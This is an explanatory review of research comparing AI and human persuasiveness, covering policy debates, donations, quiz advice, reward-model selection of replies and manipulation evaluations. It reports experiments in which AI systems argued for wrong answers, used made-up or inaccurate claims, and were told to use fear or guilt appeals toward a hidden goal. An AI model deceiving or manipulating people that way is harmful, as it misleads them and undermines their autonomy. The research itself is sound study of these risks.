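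The selected laypeople may differ from one another more than the pooled spread of 0.7 pp suggests. The researchers put the chance that a new member of this group would beat AI at 0.09%. In a normal distribution, that places the AI average about 3.1 standard deviations above the group's mean. Since the gap is 6.7 pp, the standard deviation must be about 2 pp, which is still much smaller than AI's lead.

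AI led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 pp. With about 650 AI conversations and 420 human ones per issue, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 3.5 pp between the largest and smallest of ten leads. The actual gap is 6.6 pp, so the size of AI's lead probably does depend on the issue. If the true lead has a mean of 6 pp and a standard deviation of 2 pp across issues, humans would come out ahead on fewer than one in a hundred similar issues. AI's average lead over coached debaters is only about 4 pp, so it is somewhat more plausible that those debaters would come out ahead on some issues.

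These results are good evidence that the AI systems, as a class, are more persuasive than these groups of humans on UK policy questions. They are weak evidence about rankings within either class, because the main text doesn't report how much persuasiveness varied across pairings of persuader and issue. The best AI system on one issue may not be the best on the others.

The lead also held with most audiences. The researchers divided the people being persuaded in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, and AI was significantly ahead in 45 of the 49 resulting subgroups. In the other four, the evidence was too weak to establish a lead, but this does not mean that humans were more persuasive.

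Two characteristics of the people being persuaded clearly changed the size of AI's lead, their initial opinion and their knowledge of the issue. AI led by 8.7 pp among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and by 3.7 pp among those at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move. It led by 7.0 pp at the 25th percentile of knowledge and by 5.4 pp at the 75th. Plato's Gorgias conceded that an orator would lose his advantage before an audience that knew the subject. AI lost only some of its advantage with better-informed members of the public, although specialists would be a harder test.

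### Speed, length and the number of claims

In the first study, the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI systems sent 294 words in under a second. To test whether AI won because of its speed and length, Hackenburg and colleagues added a condition to the second study that held AI to a human pace and message length. Software delayed each message by about 92 seconds. Each system also received a target length, which the researchers reset daily because some systems kept writing too much and others too little. The messages averaged 55 words.

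In the same study, the returning debaters had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They talked to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and reviewed their own transcripts, which now showed how much each persuadee's opinion had shifted. At any point in a transcript, they could see what the AI would have written instead.

Coaching made the debaters write 19% more words per message and make 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage point compared with their own earlier results, a gain too small to distinguish from zero (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). Unconstrained AI still beat them by 4.1 points, but when the AI systems wrote at human speed and length, the difference was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

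At the same length and speed, the AI systems were about as persuasive as the best-prepared humans. The slowed systems still had an effect of about 9.7 percentage points, twice that of the random laypeople in the first study. Speed and length seem to explain AI's lead over the best humans, but only part of its lead over everyone else.

Speed is a real ability, and a campaign that wants votes is unlikely to slow its AI system down. But it makes the AI's lead depend on written chat, where 300 words can arrive at once and the persuadee can read them at their own pace. The experiment's rules also slowed the humans slightly, because they could not paste in prepared text or start typing while their partner was composing a reply.

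Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI used its extra words to make more factual claims. The unconstrained systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed ones. In a straight-line fit across 13 conditions in the first two studies, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). This figure doesn't apply to differences between individual persuadees, because averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of the individual variation. Earlier work on AI persuasion had found a similar link between claim density and persuasive effect.

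The persuadees' ratings support this account. Slowing AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each on a 0–100 scale. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points. When a regression included the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and unconstrained AI was under 1 percentage point and not statistically significant.

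The disappointing result of the coaching fits too. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, so the debaters must have started at about three. On a line from their starting point (3 claims, 8.3 pp) to unconstrained AI (37 claims, 13.9 pp), with claims on a logarithmic scale, a 54% increase adds about 1 pp, which matches their gain.

The slowed AI fits the same line less well. At 12 claims, the line predicts an effect of about 11.4 pp, but the actual effect was about 9.7 pp. The coached debaters had about the same effect with fewer than five claims, so either each of their claims was more persuasive or they also persuaded people in other ways. In a regression that included the slowed AI, humans were 1.4 pp more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, a difference just short of statistical significance.

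If the account is roughly right, it supports the idea that a single mechanism works for many persuaders, since the number of claims correlated with success among both humans and AI systems. It is weaker evidence that making more claims causes the success, because the experiment varied speed and length, and the number of claims changed along with them. The claims also did not need to be true. The number of accurate claims (R² = 0.75) predicted the effect less well than the number of all claims, and persuadees who heard more falsehoods were barely more likely to suspect their partner of making things up.

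### Donations and the follow-up

Charitable giving is a more demanding test of generality because the goal is to raise money rather than change policy stances. Eighteen canvassers from the fundraising firm Appco UK competed with Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best record in the earlier studies, to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had collected £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

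Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised donations from the £1 bonus by 21.3 pp (about 21 pence per person), and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pp (about 7 pence). AI persuaded more people to donate, and its donors gave more. AI therefore outperformed the canvassers on donations as well as opinions, even though asking for money was closer to the canvassers' usual work. Its effect was about three times theirs on donations and about twice theirs on policy stances, but this comparison is loose because the outcomes are measured in different units and AI had new instructions as well as a new goal. Neither result means that people who change their opinion will act on it. The canvassers might also have done better in person, and asking for part of a £1 windfall is much easier than asking for a monthly direct debit.

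In September 2026, the researchers again contacted the people the persuaders had talked to. In the three opinion studies, 2,782 people answered the same questions 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among conversations with follow-up data, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 pp (interval 0.5 to 2.4). In the donation study, people received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

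AI thus kept its place in the ranking after most of its effect had faded. Its 13-point advantage is large for a vote or fundraising drive held on the day of the conversation. But a single conversation would gain a campaign at most a couple of points in a vote or drive the following year, whoever conducted it. The follow-up did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

### Honest and deceptive advice

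In the policy conversations, most persuadees could not find out whether their partner was right. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) instead used questions with correct answers. It first appeared as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, with Philipp Schoenegger as first author. The revised title is narrower, as is the expert study's.

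In the first experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, and the rest chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI system from 2024. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

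Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude led by 3.5 points when arguing for the correct answer and by 10.3 points when arguing for the wrong one. This difference may not mean that Claude is especially good at deceiving people, because those who took the quiz alone got 70% right, which left honest persuaders less room to change answers. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 had no significant advantage over humans when giving honest advice but a 6.5-point advantage when giving deceptive advice. That experiment had no human persuaders, so the researchers used those from the first experiment for comparison, which is less reliable than random assignment.

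These results suggest that AI's lead depends on the system and on what it has to argue. Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points ahead of humans on the first question and lost about one point per question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead on the tenth. DeepSeek began 7 points ahead and had lost nearly all of that lead by the end. Human persuaders' performance stayed level. The AI systems' decline came mainly from questions on which they argued for the wrong answer.

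An exploratory analysis suggests that quiz takers were learning which persuaders to distrust. When someone stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer despite Claude's arguments against it, they later agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human persuaders, there was almost no such gap. If the gap existed only because some people are harder to persuade, it should have appeared with human persuaders too. A ranking of persuaders based on first meetings may therefore predict later ones poorly when the audience can check the persuader's claims. Many of the people who talked to AI about UK policy took part several times, but nobody marked their answers.

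The two research teams also offer different explanations for AI's success. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", and that these words statistically accounted for part of its lead. In the policy conversations, AI used fewer of these words than humans did, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. Confidence may matter more when a quiz taker has a few moments to choose between two answers, and facts may matter more in a fifteen-minute conversation about energy policy. But the AI systems and human opponents also differed between the two projects, so the tasks may not explain the difference. Whatever the cause, AI can outperform humans by different means, so its consistent lead doesn't imply a single mechanism.

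### Why earlier studies found no consistent lead

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI and humans were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (interval −0.05 to 0.09). If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, AI's lead of 4.6 percentage points over elite debaters would be about 0.15 standard deviations, and its lead over random laypeople about 0.27.

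The results behind the average of zero vary widely, and Hölbling and colleagues attribute about 76% of the variation between comparisons to real differences rather than sampling error. A rough reconstruction from their figures puts the standard deviation of those real differences at about 0.11. The true gap between AI and humans would then be between about −0.2 and 0.2 in most settings, with humans ahead in some and AI in others. The 12 comparisons include Claude's success in the quiz, so AI can clearly win in one setting even when the average is zero. These are not strictly rank reversals, though, because the AI systems and the humans changed along with the setting.

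The meta-analysis also covers only studies found by May 2025, and the systems in them ranged from GPT-3, released in 2020, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and in five of those the message was under 200 words. Several studies measured something other than a change of opinion, such as how effective readers thought a message was.

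Hölbling and colleagues tried to identify which of these differences mattered. No factor was significant alone. In a combined model, AI did worse with single messages than in conversations, and the factors together explained 82% of the variation between results. But the model estimated six numbers from 12 data points, and it implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 when the other factors were held constant. The researchers warn that the model may be fitting noise.

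*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested an older model, GPT-4, against professional political consultants by having 4,955 Americans read single messages from one or the other. With ordinary instructions, GPT-4 was ahead by 3 to 6 points when arguing for deportations, against vaccine mandates, and that elections are rigged. On the opposite side of each issue, the difference was under 2 points and could have been due to chance. GPT-4's lead therefore depended on the position being defended, even within one issue. This might reflect weak messages from the consultants on one side as much as strong ones from GPT-4.

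In *This House Debates AI*, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. It won 51.2% of them and came sixth of 21 on average score. The judges rated the quality of the debating, not whether it changed anyone's opinion, and a system could be better at one than the other.

These results are consistent if AI's lead depends on both the quality of the system and how much it can write. A single short message removes most of AI's advantage in speed and volume, much as the 55-word limit did in the expert study, where AI only tied with coached debaters. But the newer systems were still about 5 pp ahead of random laypeople under that limit, which suggests that better systems matter too. That comparison spans two studies, and the laypeople were paid less and had no preparation. A cleaner test would compare old and new systems with the same humans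 on the same issues, once in a single short message and once in an unrestricted conversation. Conversation length would be the main explanation if the new systems lost their lead in the short messages. If they kept it, the early studies probably found no lead because their systems were weaker.

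## What makes an AI system more persuasive, and does the gain carry over?

AI systems are easier to use than people for testing whether persuasion has a shared mechanism and whether training transfers, because researchers can change one thing about a system at a time.

Before the expert study, Hackenburg had led a much larger experiment of this sort. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, studied 76,977 UK adults, 19 AI systems and 707 political stances. They measured persuasion as in the expert study, with text conversations that lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Software randomly varied the AI system, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the persuadee. These were the main gains:

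| Change | Gain (pp) | Effect before the change (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 | 6.9 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 | 6.1 |
| Reward model choosing the replies (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Instruction to use information | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Ten times the computing in initial training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
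| Reward model choosing the replies (commercial models) | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Personal details about the persuadee | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The paper reports that conversation was 52% more persuasive than a static message for GPT-4.5 and 41% more for GPT-4o, although a gain of 2.94 points over 6.1 would be 48%. Whichever figure is right, the same AI system gained more persuasiveness from being able to reply than from most of the other changes.

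### Computing power and general capability

Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to behave in particular ways, a stage called post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's scale by the computing used in the first stage. To isolate the effect of scale, they gave ten open models, which anyone can download and retrain, the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a 1.83 percentage point increase in persuasion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models that AI companies had post-trained in their own ways, the increase was only 0.32 percentage points (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85).

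Two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. Outside estimates suggest they used the same amount of computing, but the August 2024 version moved people by 8.6 pp and the March 2025 version by 11.8 pp. In a direct comparison, the gap was 3.50 pp. Based on the line fitted to all the models, it would take about 160 times as much computing to get that gain from computing alone. The newer GPT-4o also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to have used several times as much computing.

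Persuasiveness may still depend substantially on general capability. Scale is a poor measure of capability once companies post-train their models differently, and OpenAI may have improved GPT-4o at many tasks between August and March. There were also few commercial models, which is why the interval is so wide. A better test would score the same models on a broad set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and check whether the most capable were also the most persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest systems in the 2026 expert study, had the best record, which is slight evidence that they might be. But the study compared only six systems from four companies, too few to separate the effect of capability from that of their other differences.

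### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The reward model in the table is a second AI system that scores what the first one writes. To train it, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations from their first study, for which they knew how much each person's opinion had changed. They cut each conversation off after one turn, two turns and so on, and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict the final change in opinion from each fragment. To help keep it from memorising its training data, they also trained it to predict the person's next message, whether the person would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation.

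In the second study, each time a persuadee sent a message, the persuading system wrote 12 possible replies. The reward model scored all 12, and the software sent the highest-scoring one. In the third study, Hackenburg and colleagues raised the number to 20. This process did not train the persuading system itself.

The gain depends on how much the candidates differ and how well the reward model can tell them apart. If their true persuasive value follows a normal distribution, a simple approximation is

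> expected gain per reply = 1.63 × r × s

where *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true value and *r* is the correlation between that value and the reward model's scores. The 1.63 is how many standard deviations the best of 12 random draws lies above the average, and for 20 draws it is 1.87. Going from 12 candidates to 20 therefore adds only about 15% to the gain, while 12 nearly identical replies leave the reward model with almost nothing to choose between.

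The reward model helped open models much more than commercial ones. It raised the persuasive effect of the small model Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 percentage points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. For commercial models, it made no difference in the second study and added 0.80 percentage points in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that commercial post-training makes a model's replies more alike, which may explain the difference.

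They also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, chosen because people's opinions had moved furthest beyond what their characteristics predicted. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) lists this method, supervised fine-tuning, among those that can make AI more persuasive, but in the experiment it added only 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Luck in the selection was probably part of the problem. A person's final answer depends on many things besides the quality of the conversation, so many of the selected conversations may have been ordinary ones with unusually persuadable people. The reward model learned from failures as well as successes, which may have made it better at recognizing when a reply was good and when it was just lucky.

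### Is information the common ingredient?

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from the instructions given to the AI systems. In each persuasive conversation, the system received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, moved people by 8.3 pp, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 pp. The next-best instruction added 1.37 pp to the basic one. Two methods from political psychology did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the person's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the person's views. Humans might use both methods more effectively, so the result is about how well AI carries them out.

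Instructions that led models to make more fact-checkable claims also tended to make them more persuasive. The correlation across the eight instructions was 0.77, but with so few instructions the interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across their experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

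The researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose combination of system, instructions and training was predicted to be most persuasive. In these, AI moved people by 15.9 pp, compared with an average of 9.4, and made 22.5 claims instead of 5.6. At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points.

The same calculation doesn't explain the reward model's gain. On open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which predicts a gain of about 0.35 pp, but the actual gain was 2.32 pp. The first few claims may count for more than later ones, which would narrow the gap, but the reward model was probably also selecting replies that were better in other ways, perhaps clearer or more relevant to what the persuadee had just said. Information is a good candidate for a common ingredient, but there are almost certainly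 others.

Falsehood doesn't seem to make an AI system more persuasive, even though the two often went together. Only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. To test whether inaccuracy itself helped, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. It was no more persuasive than when simply told to use information, but the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. In other analyses, conditions with more false claims were also not more persuasive, for a given total number of claims.

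The small benefit of personal details also fits a shared mechanism. The researchers tried adding people's opinions and reasons to the AI's instructions, training it on personalized conversations, and giving the reward model details such as age and party. On average, personalization added 0.43 pp (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 pp. If a retired Conservative and a young Green voter needed very different arguments, knowing in advance which one was typing should have helped more than that. But even a system without these details could read what the persuadee wrote and adapt, so the experiment measures only the benefit of knowing about someone beforehand, which is smaller than the full benefit of adapting to them.

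Information may also look like the common ingredient partly because AI systems favour it. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations in which five AI systems answered everyday questions without being told to persuade. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of AI turns, compared with 22.6% of human replies to the same questions on Reddit. The mix of techniques varied by system and topic. Qwen3 used more positive emotion than the other systems, and encouragement appeared in 53.1% of AI turns in conversations about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. The study didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, so it can't show whether encouragement worked better than logic in those conversations. But most of the evidence that information persuades comes from arguments about policy, and it may be a poor guide to conversations in which people want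 comfort.

### Does persuasion training carry over?

The reward model was trained on one set of conversations and tested on new ones with new people, so its benefit extended to people outside the training conversations. But the tests included no new issues, because the training conversations covered all 707 stances and the later studies drew on 697 of them. To test transfer between issues, the researchers would have had to leave some stances out of training, say by training on 600 and testing on the other 107.

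There is some reason to expect the gain to carry over to new issues. The first study had about 26,000 persuasive conversations on the 697 stances, or around 37 per stance. Because individual answers vary so much, that is very little data for learning what works only on a single issue, such as rail fares. The reward model probably learned mostly from patterns that recur across issues. It is much less certain that the gain would carry over to another goal, because the researchers did not test whether a reward model trained on policy opinions would help to raise money.

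Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, tested transfer more directly, although with a loose measure of persuasion. They collected pairs of tweets that the same company had posted within 45 days of each other, with similar meanings but very different numbers of likes. They then trained Vicuna 13B, a small open model, to predict likes, write tweets that would earn a given number, and rewrite unpopular tweets in the style of popular ones. Afterwards, they tested it on other tasks. The table compares it with its untrained version and four larger or newer models:

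| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, untrained | Vicuna, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the more-liked tweet (% correct) | 62.1 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 51.5 | 50.1 | 80.9 |
| Rewriting tweets (Elo rating) | 1251 | 1213 | 1187 | 1092 | 877 | 1293 |
| Matching a tweet to its intended audience (% correct) | 59 | 58 | 52 | 45 | 27 | 52 |
| Predicting users' votes on captions (% correct) | 65 | 61 | 64 | 51 | 49 | 59 |
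| Predicting opinions after an argument (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

Training moved Vicuna from last place to first on the two tasks closest to its training. On the other three, it improved a great deal but did not lead. Its accuracy in predicting which of a company's blog posts would attract many views also rose from 50% to 62% (chance is 33%). Singh and colleagues conclude that persuasive ability developed in one domain transfers to others.

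That conclusion is stronger than these tests can support. In every task except rewriting tweets, the model only predicts or recognizes what works, which it might do well without being able to persuade anyone. Another AI model trained on the same kind of data judged the rewritten tweets, and it may have favored a style it had learned itself. Likes are also an odd measure of persuasion, since people often like a tweet because they already agree with it.

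Another problem with the opinion test is that a model could do well by predicting no change. Each model saw the opinion a person held before reading an argument and had to predict their opinion afterwards. If most people changed little, repeating the first opinion would score well, and the comparison doesn't include that strategy. Untrained Vicuna was also so poor at these tasks that some of its improvement may have come from learning how to answer forecasting questions. Training a copy of Vicuna for just as long on forecasts unrelated to persuasion would help check this. The cleanest test would be to train a system to change opinions on policy, then compare its success at getting donations with that of the same system without the training.

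### Do persuasion tests rank models alike?

If persuasiveness is one capability, different tests of it should rank AI models in roughly the same order. OpenAI used three very different tests in its safety reports for new models in 2024 and 2025. In ChangeMyView, people rated models' replies to posts from the Reddit forum of that name, and OpenAI compared the ratings with those for human replies. In MakeMePay, one model tried to talk another into handing over money. In MakeMeSay, one model tried to get another to say a secret word without working out what it was. Only ChangeMyView used human judges, and it measured how they rated the replies, not whether they changed their minds. A model that can trick another model into paying may be exploiting a weakness that people don't share. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework and said it would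 handle persuasion risks by other means, such as its usage rules.

Comparing rankings requires giving the same models several tests, as Singh and colleagues did. Their five tests rank the models similarly if trained Vicuna is excluded. GPT-4o always comes first, GPT-3.5 fourth and untrained Vicuna last, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B trade second and third place. The rank correlation between any two tests is at least 0.9. But these five models differ so widely in general ability that they would probably finish in much the same order on a history exam, so the agreement may be weak evidence about persuasion in particular.

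Trained Vicuna is an exception to that order. It beats GPT-4o by almost 19 points at picking the more-liked tweet but loses to it by 6 at predicting votes on captions. General-purpose models may therefore keep roughly the same order from test to test, while a model trained for one kind of persuasion can rank first at that kind and fall behind on others. Likewise, the small Llama model with its reward model matched the older GPT-4o on policy opinions but might not match it at raising money.

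## Does success on one topic predict success on another?

Persuasive skill is specific to the issue only if different methods work better on different topics. For example, a campaigner who lists costs and benefits might persuade more people about recycling than a rival who talks about conscience, but fewer people about abortion. If some topics are just harder for every persuader, that doesn't show that the skill is issue-specific.

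Most of the evidence comes from experiments on messages, not on the people who write them. It is still relevant to persuaders, because people who argue the same way about everything can succeed only on topics where that method works. Those who vary their method by topic could do well on all of them, but only if they can tell which method each topic needs.

### Which kinds of argument suit which issues

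In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) examined whether some kinds of argument are stronger whatever the issue. They identified 14 common rhetorical elements in UK parliamentary debates, including appeals to expertise, comparisons with other countries, metaphors and attacks on opponents' motives. For each of 12 policies, such as a third runway at Heathrow or a tax on sugar, they used each element to write one argument in favour and one against, adapting politicians' words where they could, for a total of 336 arguments.

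In June 2019, 3,317 members of a UK survey panel compared pairs of arguments on four of the policies. They said which argument in each pair was more persuasive, or that the two were about the same. Blumenau and Lauderdale used the answers to estimate a strength for every argument, much as the Elo system rates debaters from their wins and losses. They then split each strength into three parts:

> strength of an argument = side of the issue + rhetorical element + remainder

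The side term accounts for how much people like the position itself, since a weak argument for a popular policy may beat a strong argument for an unpopular one. The element term is the average advantage of an element, such as metaphor, across all 12 policies. The remainder is what these two terms don't predict, similar to the interaction between a persuader and an issue.

Appeals to expertise were strongest on average, although the model's estimated probability that they were the best of the 14 elements was only 53%. Metaphors and attacks on motives were the weakest. The other elements had similar averages, and arguments using the same element differed from one another much more than these averages did. Comparisons with other countries were among the strongest arguments in the experiment for nationalising the railways and taxing sugar, but among the weakest for wider surveillance powers and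 closing large shops on Boxing Day. Appeals to national greatness worked fairly well against fracking but badly against expanding Heathrow.

This doesn't prove that country comparisons suit some issues better than others. The experiment had only one country comparison for each side of each policy, so the remainder reflects both how well the method fits the issue and how good the particular text was. The argument for the sugar tax may have succeeded because it used a good example. If Blumenau and Lauderdale had written several country comparisons for the same policy, they could have checked whether all of them did well. Either way, knowing that comparisons can be persuasive isn't enough. A speaker also needs to know what other countries have done about sugar, and that knowledge doesn't help in an argument about surveillance.

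Participants in this experiment judged how persuasive the arguments were, which is different from being persuaded. Blumenau and Lauderdale therefore ran another experiment with different people, and the first group's judgements strongly predicted how far and in which direction each argument changed opinions. The size of the change again varied widely between issues, but part of that variation may only mean that opinions on some issues are easier to change.

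Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, looked for similar variation in the wording of arguments. They scored texts on 15 features, such as evidence, logical connection, emotion and politeness, mostly by counting words and patterns. They used the scores to predict which texts had succeeded in four collections of English arguments. Depending on the collection, success meant being picked as the more convincing of two arguments, earning a delta on ChangeMyView, getting a higher rating for quality, or producing a measured change in a reader's opinion.

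In the collection of paired arguments, evidence was the most consistent predictor of winning across topics, but the predictive value of other features varied widely. In a debate about whether a bad father is better than none, a one-standard-deviation increase in language about consequences roughly doubled the predicted odds of winning. In a debate about who should count as the founder of Singapore, the same increase lowered the predicted odds by about 45%, perhaps because little now depends on the answer.

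These are associations, so they don't show what a writer should change. People who cite evidence may also know more about the subject or write more carefully. If that explains their success, adding statistics to a bad argument would not make it a good one. To test whether evidence causes success, researchers would have to add it to some copies of an argument and keep everything else the same. Chance probably also explains some of the variation between topics. Each topic had only about 700 pairs of arguments, and several of the features tend to occur together, which makes it hard to estimate the value of each one.

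The features were also poor at predicting actual changes of opinion. In the collection that measured these changes, roughly 33% of cases counted as successful persuasion, compared with 36% of the cases that the more detailed version of the index classified as persuasive.

### From the average to the next case

A method that works on average may still fail on the next topic. Researchers can estimate how likely that is with a *prediction interval*, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study will probably fall. It is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values for the average. Suppose that hundreds of experiments compare stories with plain arguments. The confidence interval will be narrow, because so many experiments pin down the average advantage of stories very precisely. But if stories helped in most of the experiments and did harm in the rest,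 the prediction interval will stay wide however many more experiments researchers run. Roughly,

> 95% prediction interval = average effect ± 2 × √(variance of true effects between studies + squared standard error of the average)

Only the standard error shrinks as studies accumulate.

In 2021, communication researchers calculated prediction intervals for 30 choices that a writer might face, such as whether to tell a story, mention opposing arguments, or stress gains instead of losses. They used 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The better option usually had a small advantage. The median correlation between the choice and persuasion was 0.10, or a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation between the two versions of a message. For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included both positive and negative values, so the option that is better on average could do worse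 in the next study.

A typical interval ran from −0.16 to 0.37. If true effects follow a normal distribution, their average is about 0.10 and their standard deviation about 0.13, so the option that is usually better would be worse in about one new case in five. General advice about messages therefore has some value, but the gain from following it is usually small, and a writer won't know in advance which cases are the exceptions.

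Topic explains only part of this variation, because the studies also differed in audience, medium and wording. When the researchers looked at one condition at a time, such as stories in print, the results were hardly more consistent. Of 93 averages for single conditions, 90 had prediction intervals that included effects in both directions. Simple categories like "print" may miss what makes a story persuasive. In a review of persuasion research for political scientists, Druckman likewise describes the field as fragmented, "with few generalizable findings".

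Election campaigns have a strong motive to find advice that works in every race. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning US campaigns ran through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. The experiments covered 617 ads from 51 campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. The analysis used the complete archive, so campaigns couldn't withhold the ads that failed.

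| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (pp) | Standard deviation of true effects (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The averages suggest that persuading voters was harder for everyone in some elections. A presidential ad in 2020 would have had to be five standard deviations better than the average one to match an average ad from 2018. Presumably most voters already had firm opinions of the presidential candidates. But the averages don't show whether the people who made the best ads in 2018 would also have made the best ones in 2020.

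To look for methods that carry over, Hewitt and colleagues recorded features of each ad, including its tone, its messenger, the emotions it aimed at and the facts it gave about candidates. They took ideas about what works from academic research and practitioners. Some practitioners worried, for example, that pushy ads would put voters off or that cheap-looking ones would fail, and others thought an ad should ask explicitly for a vote. Hewitt and colleagues found at best limited support for any of these ideas in the archive. Features that predicted larger effects in the 2018 races below the presidency did not predict them in the same kind of race in 2020.

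This counts against general rules, but less strongly than it might seem. The ads' true effects varied much less in 2020 than in 2018. If a feature's benefit shrank in proportion, a feature that added one point in 2018 would have added only about a third of a point in 2020, which is harder to detect. The archive also provides a test of practitioners' rules, but not of their judgement of particular ads. A consultant with mistaken theories might still recognise a good ad without being able to explain why it works.

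Campaigns can find persuasive ads without a theory of what persuades by making several and testing them. The archive has about four ads per experiment, and the best of four random draws from a normal distribution is on average about one standard deviation above the mean. A campaign that could identify its best ad would therefore raise the expected effect from 2.3 points to about 3.8 in conditions like those of 2018, but only from 0.8 to 1.1 in a race like the 2020 presidential election. These estimates are optimistic, because real tests are noisy and ads from the same campaign may resemble one another. Even so, Hewitt and colleagues' simulations suggest campaigns should spend more than 10% of their media budgets on testing.

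A campaign that is good at testing ads could become more persuasive on any topic, even if the winning ad on one topic doesn't help on the next. This is a general ability of a sort, though it comes from a procedure and a budget more than from anyone's talent for argument. The reward model that chose the best of 12 AI replies works similarly, but it predicts which reply will persuade instead of testing each one on voters.

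### One AI model in three domains

AI systems led human persuaders on all ten issues in the UK experiments, but all ten were about public policy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compared policy with finance and health. Its nine studies used the Gemini 3 Pro model and included 10,101 people, covering each domain in the UK, the US and India.

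In the policy studies, participants gave their opinion of a national policy. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two fictitious supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. Everyone marked a starting position on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, and the rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which also argued for one side.

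Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini a hidden goal in every conversation. For half of the participants, they also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or make up information. Afterwards, participants marked their position again and could act on it, first by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and then by committing some of their bonus.

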